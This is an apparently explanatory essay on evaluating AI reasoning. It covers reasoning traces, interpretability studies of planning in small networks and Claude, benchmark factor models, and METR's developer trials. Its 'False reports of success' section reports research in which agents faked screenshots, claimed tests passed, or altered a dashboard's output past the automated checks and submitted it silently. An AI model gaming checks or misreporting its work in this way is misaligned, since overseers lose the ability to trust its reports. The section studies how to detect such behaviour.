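*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, succeed at block-stacking tasks, which resemble another of Apple's four puzzles. Gemini 3.0 Pro also did well when the researchers disguised the task so that it no longer seemed to be about blocks, which makes it less likely that the model relied on memorised solutions.

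The analysis relied partly on counts of Gemini's reasoning tokens. The count rose linearly with the number of logical steps in the problem, as expected if the model works through them one at a time. A tester can make this comparison without reading the reasoning, as long as the developer reports its length. The comparison can't show that the model took the right steps, but there is no obvious reason for a model reciting an answer to produce more tokens for each extra step.

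Long chains of steps remain difficult without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different kind of problem that researchers can make deeper by adding steps:

| Depth of the problem | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

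Letting the models write and run code largely solved the problem. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 1% without tools to 88% with them. As when Lawsen asked for a program, the models could describe a procedure that they couldn't reliably carry out themselves.

Reasoning models have also had much more impressive successes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's paper with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Evidently, a model can find a new proof even if it can't list hundreds of disk moves. Proofs may need fewer exact repetitions and more choices about what to try, so performance on one kind of task is a poor guide to performance on the other.

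### False reports of success

In the hint experiment, a model used information that its reasoning didn't mention. Agents can do something similar when they tell the user what they achieved at the end of a task. Researchers investigated this in 2026, mainly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose chain of thought is public.

Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as requested. In one, a user asks for a dark mode on a website and a screenshot of the result, but the browser that takes the screenshot isn't installed. The agent might make a fake screenshot and present it without saying it's fake. In another, the user asks the agent to fix a bug and confirm that all the tests pass, but the tests can't run.

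When agents misrepresented their work in situations like these, their chain of thought often contained no plan to deceive. In a typical case, the agent wrote only "Let me summarize what I've done," so someone searching its reasoning for signs of dishonesty would have found nothing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents intended to mislead or just had a habit of writing positive summaries.

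Sometimes the chain of thought is much more revealing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to undo its changes if it failed. In one run, it reached 143 milliseconds by changing the picture so much that only 7.7% of the output still matched. It wrote several times in its chain of thought that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and eventually argued that the instructions didn't explicitly require the same output. It then submitted the work without mentioning the change. This behaviour appeared in only two of 77 runs.

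A reader would have caught the dashboard case from the reasoning alone. To catch the fake screenshot, the reader would need to compare the final report with the log of actions, which shows that the browser never ran. This check also works when the developer withholds the reasoning.

### Two ways to misread a trace

A model's fluent description of a method is poor evidence that it used the method, because models learn to write convincing explanations from the same kind of training that teaches them to write anything else. Claude, for instance, has said it added numbers using the method taught in schools when its network was doing something else. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes wrote plausible rough calculations that wrongly suggested it might have completed a task.

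A description is more useful when a reader can check it against what the model does next. ARC Prize made this check for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but had trouble choosing one. In a game about reflections, it mentioned the mirror effect, then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Although the scores were almost the same, the traces suggest that Opus needed to question its theory, while GPT-5.5 needed to test one of its ideas and stick with it. Readers can check both diagnoses against the moves in the replays.

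It is also a mistake to discount a solver because its trace is short, strange or missing. The models Apple tested wrote less when they were failing, but a model may also write little because it finds a problem easy. Astra's terse notes on ARC-AGI-3 would look like nonsense to someone who didn't know the games, and it has answered hard mathematics questions without writing any reasoning. In each case, how the solver copes when the problem changes is much better evidence of its ability than the length or style of its trace.

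One way to test solvers on the ConceptARC puzzle about the top and bottom objects is to swap the colour numbers throughout it. A solver that has understood the puzzle should still remove the same two objects. If Gemini follows its stated rule, it may remove different ones when shapes are the same size. A tester can also make the swap for a model that states no rule and see which objects it removes.

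## Evidence from inside networks that solve problems silently

A tester can swap the colours in a ConceptARC puzzle and infer the solver's method from how it responds. A tester with access to a network's weights can also change the network while keeping the task the same. Researchers have done this mostly with small networks that play games or solve puzzles without producing text, and more recently with language models.

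### Changing the network instead of the task

An ablation removes or alters one part of a system to measure how much performance depends on it. The part may belong to the training, such as some of the data, or to the network's internal state. An ablation is evidence against a claim of reasoning if the score hardly changes without the part that supposedly does the reasoning, or if it drops sharply without a cue that reasoning shouldn't need. Clever Hans, for example, did much worse when he couldn't see the questioner.

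Interpretability researchers read and change a network's internal states. To read them, they usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers that pass through its layers). To change them, they can copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another (patching) or add a pattern of numbers that represents a particular idea (steering).

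Being able to read a future move or word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, but the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen say that a language model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-up.

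Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a similar standard for planning in agents that play games. The agent must form a sequence of future actions, evaluate it by predicting the consequences, and act on it. An agent that always pushes the nearest box may look as if it is planning, but it has no internal representation of its tenth move that researchers could find or change.

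### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. The model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, a thousandth as many as Gemma 3 27B. It takes in a grid and outputs a grid, without using language. Its designers reported that it scored 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Like ConceptARC's puzzles, these tasks give a few example pairs of grids and a new grid to solve.

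HRM has two modules, a slow one meant to plan and a fast one meant to handle details. After the modules exchange results a few times, the network produces a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, it runs again from where it left off. This repetition is called the outer loop.

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation found the first result impressive for such a small model. If HRM had merely been tuned to the public tasks, its score might have fallen to about 10% or less. For *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the foundation then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public tasks:

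| What ARC Prize changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Came within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allowed two rounds of the outer loop instead of one | Rose by 13 points |
| Allowed eight rounds instead of one | Doubled |
| Trained only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without 560 others | Fell from 41% to 31% |
| Made 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Hardly changed |

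The hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contributed little to its performance. ARC Prize mainly credited training on the tasks that HRM would face in the test, along with the outer loop and the use of altered copies of puzzles, which were rotated, flipped or had their colours swapped.

HRM's training used the example pairs, which every solver is allowed to see, and never the test answers, so it wasn't cheating in the usual sense. Unusually, though, HRM answers each puzzle without seeing the examples. It receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so it must already have learned which transformation goes with that label. ARC Prize describes this as memorising solutions to specific tasks, and also as using training to write a small program for each task into the weights.

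The second description is fairer, because the stored rule still has to work on a grid that HRM has never seen. Either way, HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training. A person can start work after seeing three examples, whereas the run on 100 hidden tasks took more than nine hours, including training.

ARC Prize trained one version of HRM with up to 16 rounds of the outer loop and then allowed it only one round in the test. That version scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single round. The loop therefore helped more by improving what the network learned during training than by letting it work longer on each test puzzle.

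### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further by replacing HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, beating HRM with a quarter of the parameters and no hierarchy. ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards.

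*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports ablations of the published network, TRM. TRM usually takes a vote among 1,000 outputs per puzzle, which scored 10.75 points higher than a single output. When the testers replaced a puzzle's label with a blank or a random one, accuracy fell to zero.

TRM scores zero without the label because the label is its only link to the examples, and no solver could work out the rule from the new grid alone. The ablation does show that TRM works out the rule during training and only retrieves it during the test. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it can reason about an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot, which is what people usually want ARC-AGI-1 to measure.

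### Refining or guessing

Sudoku is a better test of what the loop does because every puzzle has the same rules. HRM solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus on which several language models from early 2025 scored zero. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) followed HRM's answers from round to round.

On individual puzzles, HRM's error typically stayed flat for many rounds and then dropped to zero in a single round. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly, as if HRM were gradually improving its answer. In many failures, the internal state settled on a wrong answer and stayed there.

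Ren and Liu also gave HRM Sudokus with only one row or one cell left blank. It reached and kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and it never solved some puzzles with one blank cell. A person who could solve extreme Sudokus would hardly fail at this. HRM, however, had trained only on hard puzzles. Adding easier versions to its training fixed the problem and raised its score on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

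Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing" instead of "reasoning". They tested this by giving HRM more guesses, using altered versions of each puzzle and several trained copies of the network. The extra guesses and the easier training puzzles together raised the score to 96.9%.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the same network more favourably, as refining a solution step by step. When they erased the slow module's state at every step, the share of correct Sudoku cells fell by 19.3 percentage points. When they replaced that state with one from a different puzzle, the network's output shifted towards the other puzzle's numbers. The slow module's state therefore holds the solution in progress. In mazes, the fast module's state held more of the solution. Copying it from another maze destroyed 43% to 56% of valid routes from the fourth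 step onwards.

These experiments show where HRM stores its answer. They don't settle how HRM improves it, because Rodrigues and Kang averaged progress over puzzles, and Ren and Liu had already found that the average falls smoothly even when individual answers change suddenly.

The study suggests that a probe can detect information that a network doesn't rely on to solve a problem. From the slow module's state, a probe could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule against repeating a digit in a row. This doesn't establish that HRM solves Sudokus by checking for conflicts, because when Rodrigues and Kang removed the patterns that the probes had relied on, performance suffered no more than when they removed random patterns. They got a similar result with a more elaborate method that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features. Removing the 50 most active features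 lowered the share of correct cells by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40.

HRM might still use information about conflicts. If it stores the same information in several places, removing one copy will do little harm. But the probe result alone can't show that the network uses what the probe reads.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a program that searches through possible moves, but they switched off the search, so the network had to choose each move in one forward pass. The network still had a rating above 2,600 on Lichess, a popular chess website.

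The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't, so that simple patterns were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before it moves the knight.

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could alter one square at a time. They patched in activations from a slightly different position and measured the effect on the first move. Altering the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, enough on average to reduce a 50% probability of choosing the right first move to 13%. Altering the most damaging of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle would have reduced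 the same 50% only to about 37%.

One connection in the network often carried information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Erasing that connection reduced the probability from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Erasing the other 4,095 connections in the same component together had a much smaller effect.

A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training. The patching experiments point to the same squares, which makes the case for look-ahead much stronger than the probe alone would.

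The study covered only positions likely to require look-ahead, and it followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layor gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the last layers tended to favour safer play. When the researchers steered the network away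 from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

A benchmark would count all 8,648 as failures, although the network had found each solution before discarding it. No change of harness would have revealed that the network could find these solutions. The discarded solutions also show that researchers who find a good algorithm inside a network still have to test how often that algorithm determines the network's output.

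### Plans that researchers could edit

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. The agent runs its network three times before each move.

Some probes were trained to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step there and from which direction. Others predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. The probes did far better when given the agent's internal state than when given only the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

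Next, the researchers tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probes had learned for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for a move in the direction of the long route at the start of that route. If the arrows were a plan, the agent should now take the long route.

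| Layer changed | Agent took the long route | Same test, random patterns | Agent pushed a box the long way | Same test, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are an important control because any large disturbance may change an agent's usual behavior. Success rates varied widely among the random patterns, but the learned patterns did better in every comparison.

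The agent had to find its own way along the rest of the long route, and probes detected the new route in its internal state after only four steps. This suggests that the researchers edited the agent's plan, although repeating the "never" pattern at every step may also have steered it away from the short route.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues show examples of it dropping a blocked route and forming a longer one. They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, and the routes in its internal state became more accurate as it waited. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. The network's connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back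 along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

This is the clearest case of silent planning in any of these networks. It is also one of the easiest to study, because the board had only 64 squares and the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would have to contain. GPT-6 Astra would be harder to study on ARC-AGI-3, even with access to its weights, since each game has its own rules and researchers wouldn't know which concepts to look for.

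### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models are much larger, and their subject matter is open-ended. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features activate which others to guess how the model reached an answer, then tested the guess by changing those features in the original model.

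For example, Claude correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found features representing Texas in the steps between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin alone would not have produced that answer. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so the model was using a shortcut and reasoning at the same time.

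The same experiment would also be informative on the boron question, which Astra sometimes answered without writing anything, but only OpenAI could run it. If replacing Belgrade with another capital changed the element to match, Astra must have been using the capital as a step.

In another example, Claude received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. The researchers had set out to show that Claude improvised until the end of the line.

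Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write a line that ended in "habit". When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude wrote a line ending in the added word 70% of the time. This satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the representation changed the last word and the words that led up to it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the features the researchers used may not have captured the plan.

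Claude used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Combining these results gives 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, so the method isn't just a memorised answer to one sum. The year before the journal began ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and Claude correctly predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

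Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even when it succeeds, it captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The examples show that a language model can plan and reason in steps without writing them down, but not how often it does.

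### Larger models and loops

Several studies in 2026 looked for the same abilities in open models. Hanna and Ameisen tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". The smallest models always produced "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Erasing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Strengthening the same features in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

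The Qwen models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme changed the last word about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break. But patching those activations redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma 3 27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best layer. Patching had almost no effect in the others because they drew on the first line's rhyming word when generating the rhyme. Llama 3.1 70B was one of these, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but even the low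 end is well above the near-zero effect in the other models.

*What's the plan?* (2026) uses different measures and finds signs of planning even in the smallest models it covers. These signs grow stronger with model size and with training to follow instructions. The studies find that models often represent a rhyme early, but their results differ on how many models use that representation to write the line.

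Looped language models may be more like Astra. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many of these models, each layer's output settles towards a fixed value as the loops continue. Each loop also tends to go through the same stages as an ordinary network. If Astra works this way, its extra loops may repeat familiar processing and eventually add little. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracks eight such models from loop to loop and also warns against assuming that more loops always improve a model's predictions.

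### From a state that matters to a plan

Erasing almost any heavily used state will hurt a network's performance, so a drop in performance is weak evidence that the state holds a plan. When Rodrigues and Kang erased HRM's slow state, accuracy fell, but it would also have fallen if the state had held a finished guess or a copy of the puzzle. A change that produces a specific, predicted result is much more informative. The Sokoban agent took the long route that researchers had chosen for it, and when researchers replaced Texas with another U.S. state inside Claude, it named that state's capital. Both results are hard to explain unless the altered states represent what the researchers think they represent.

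Evidence from inside networks is strongest for small ones. Leela's network has 109 million parameters, and Rodrigues and Kang caution that their findings about a 27-million-parameter model may not hold for other models. Nobody has published a comparable study of a frontier model working through a long task.

### Methods unlike ours

A defender of networks that solve problems silently could object that researchers are wrong to look for human methods. People plan routes and carry the one when they add, but a network may solve the same problems in another way and be just as competent. Claude adds 36 and 59 by a method that isn't taught in schools, and it gets the right answer. Block likewise allowed that his Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information differently from people.

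The objection is right that resemblance to human reasoning is a poor standard. "Guessing" isn't necessarily a criticism of HRM either, since many good programs solve Sudokus by trying a number and backing up if it leads to a contradiction. But such a program checks its answer against the rules to determine when it has finished, whereas HRM sometimes settled on a wrong answer and sometimes changed a right one. HRM's method was a problem because it was unreliable in ways that its 55% score didn't reveal, and it would have been just as unreliable if it had looked more human.

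Knowing about an unfamiliar method can also help predict unfamiliar mistakes. If Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should produce an answer that is off by a multiple of ten. For 36 + 59, Claude might answer 85 or 105, but it should rarely answer 94. A person who forgets to carry the one also gets 85, so that error wouldn't distinguish between the two methods, but 105 would be hard to explain as a forgotten carry. Anyone could look for this pattern in a model's wrong answers without seeing its weights or reasoning.

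## Whether scores predict other tests and real work

A benchmark score can be useful to an employer who can't see an agent's reasoning or examine its network, as long as it predicts how well the agent will do on other tests or at paid work. Researchers can study the link with other tests using published scores alone. The link with paid work is harder to study, because somebody has to judge the work.

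### One ability behind many scores

Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations has a mathematical counterpart, the latent factor model. It assumes that scores on many tests depend on a few abilities that nobody can observe directly, plus errors peculiar to each test. In its simplest form,

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

For an AI model, *x* lists its scores as differences from the average on each test, and *f* lists its hidden abilities, or factors. *L* contains the loadings, which show how strongly each ability affects each test, and *e* is whatever the abilities don't explain, such as the effect of a confusing instruction.

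Suppose three AI models take tests in algebra, geometry and trivia. The average score on each test is 50, and one hidden ability links the tests:

| AI model | Hidden ability | Algebra (loading 20) | Geometry (loading 15) | Trivia (loading 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 31 (predicted 30) | 34 (predicted 35) | 52 (predicted 48) |
| B | 0 | 48 (predicted 50) | 52 (predicted 50) | 42 (predicted 50) |
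| C | 1 | 71 (predicted 70) | 64 (predicted 65) | 56 (predicted 52) |

C's predicted algebra score is 50 + 20 × 1 = 70. Its actual score is 71, so the error is 1. Algebra and geometry scores depend heavily on the hidden ability and trivia scores hardly do, as we would expect if the ability were mathematical. If trivia also had a loading of 20, the ability might be a general skill at taking tests.

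In practice, researchers know only the scores, and software searches for the abilities and loadings that fit them best. Three AI models would be far too few, because many combinations of abilities and loadings would fit their nine scores. Even with thousands of models, the software can't identify what the ability is. If C were the largest of the three models and A the smallest, the "mathematical ability" could reflect model size instead.

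### How much of the shared factor is size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford tested this suspicion on 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each model had answered 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and counting objects. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64.

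In a standard latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. An earlier study of 591 models called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size.

The evidence for this is mixed. Size explains 47% of the variation in the factor, which is a lot for a single variable. But when Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models must share strengths and weaknesses for other reasons too. Those reasons could include better training data and contamination that affects many tasks at once.

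Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each hidden ability depend partly on size:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *ε*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly the ability depends on size, and *ε* is the part that size doesn't explain. The model also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, so weak models score near the level of guessing and strong ones approach 100%. The dominant factor then split into three large ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion caused by ignoring size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to come mostly from the curve.

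Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task the statistical model hadn't seen. The test hid one task at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. It then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how that task depended on the abilities, and predicted the highest 20%:

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error (on a transformed scale) |
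|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| An earlier method that summarises the other scores | 1.473 |
| The structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

The structured model predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks, so scores on other tasks contain useful information that size doesn't. Its advantage over the earlier method is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70% of the improvement in the average.

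The sample of 4,395 models is also less varied than its size implies, because public leaderboards contain many near-copies of the same models. The earlier study cut its sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove such copies. None of the 19 tasks requires an agent to act, so the results don't show whether scores on short questions predict how well an agent will do over hundreds of steps.

### Predicting agents' scores from cheap questions

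In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for 100 short questions that could predict a model's score on an agent benchmark, because testing one model on the full benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days. They had results for 14 AI models on four agent benchmarks and on 19 cheaper benchmarks, which together contain nearly 60,000 questions.

For each cheap question, they calculated how closely the models' results matched their ranking on the agent benchmark. They chose some questions for this reason alone. They chose others because they also reflected the main differences between models across all the cheap questions. A regression then gave each chosen question a weight:

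predicted agent score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

where each *x* is the model's result on one question. To test the method fairly, Song and colleagues left out one model, chose and weighted the questions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They did this for all 14 models. In the results, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 would mean that it was unrelated to the real one:

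| Agent benchmark | Average error, in percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require web research) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing bugs shown in images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

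A tester who instead ran a random sample of the agent tasks would have to spend about 100 times as much to predict as accurately.

PACE has both its smallest error and its worst ranking on SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, Song and colleagues tried a standard method called lasso. Its ranking was almost unrelated to the real one (0.15), yet its average error was only 2.82 points. Small errors must be easy to achieve on this benchmark, presumably because the models' scores are close together, so PACE's error of 2.09 points is a modest achievement.

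Lasso also shows the risk of choosing from 60,000 questions with only 14 models. When fitted to all 14 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, it reproduced them with an error of 0.00 points. With that many questions, some combination will match any 14 numbers by chance, so the match is no evidence that Lasso can predict another model's score. PACE reduces this risk by judging each question separately. It also repeatedly resamples the agent tasks so that the weights don't depend too heavily on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Without the resampling, the average rank correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

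### Why a good prediction doesn't show competence

PACE selected 100 questions to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks involve only text, but 65 of the questions involve images and only seven involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could answer the simple coding questions, so visual puzzles were better at distinguishing the models.

Choosing questions this way makes sense for prediction, but it means the predictor doesn't measure programming ability. If a developer trained a model on visual puzzles until it could answer all of them, the model's predicted score for fixing bugs would rise, even though it might not fix any more bugs than before.

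Two scores can rise together because they share a cause. Larger models tend to know more trivia and to fix more bugs, so a trivia score can help predict bug-fixing even though knowing trivia doesn't fix bugs. Contamination can have the same effect if developers who train on one benchmark's answers tend to train on another's. An accurate prediction of a benchmark's scores also reproduces some of that benchmark's errors, such as SWE-bench Verified's rejection of some correct repairs.

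Construct validity requires related tests to agree, but tests can also agree because they share a flaw.

The relation may also fail to hold when a new model works differently. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for a new architecture or training method. GPT-6 Astra would be hard to predict because, without written reasoning, it can answer many short questions that earlier models couldn't. A predictor based on older models will overrate Astra if its lead is larger on short questions than on long tasks, and underrate it if the lead is smaller. Testers could check this by publishing a prediction for Astra before running the agent benchmarks. They would need to use the harness that Song and colleagues used for all 14 models, because changing it could shift the score by more than PACE's average error.

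### Developers working with and without AI

A benchmark score could perfectly predict other benchmark scores and still be a poor guide to real work. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects real programming, which METR (2026) has since updated. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task.

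Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The programmer Simon Willison points out that, after the study, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. People who use an agent every day can therefore be wrong about whether it saves them time.

The best models of the period could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. This is consistent with the trial, because an agent can fix half of a set of bugs and still slow down an expert, who has to explain the task, read the result and repair its mistakes. The trial measured a person and a tool working together on code the person knew well, and the agent's solo ability is only one influence on that result.

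METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero effect. METR also considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

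AI was likely to help most on the missing tasks, so it probably saved more time than the trial suggests. METR thinks AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026 but can't say how much faster.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit from AI. If developers can tell even roughly in advance which tasks suit AI, then holding back those tasks from the experiment would have lowered the estimate, as METR suspected.

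### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR (2026) also compared benchmark scores with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a project. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and said whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

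Maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections must therefore reflect differences between reviewers, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even on this scale, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. They rejected some for poor style and others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported bug, so the benchmark scores also overstated how often the repairs worked.

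Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The study is good evidence of what the models produced under those conditions but weaker evidence of their competence. It doesn't cover any model from 2026.

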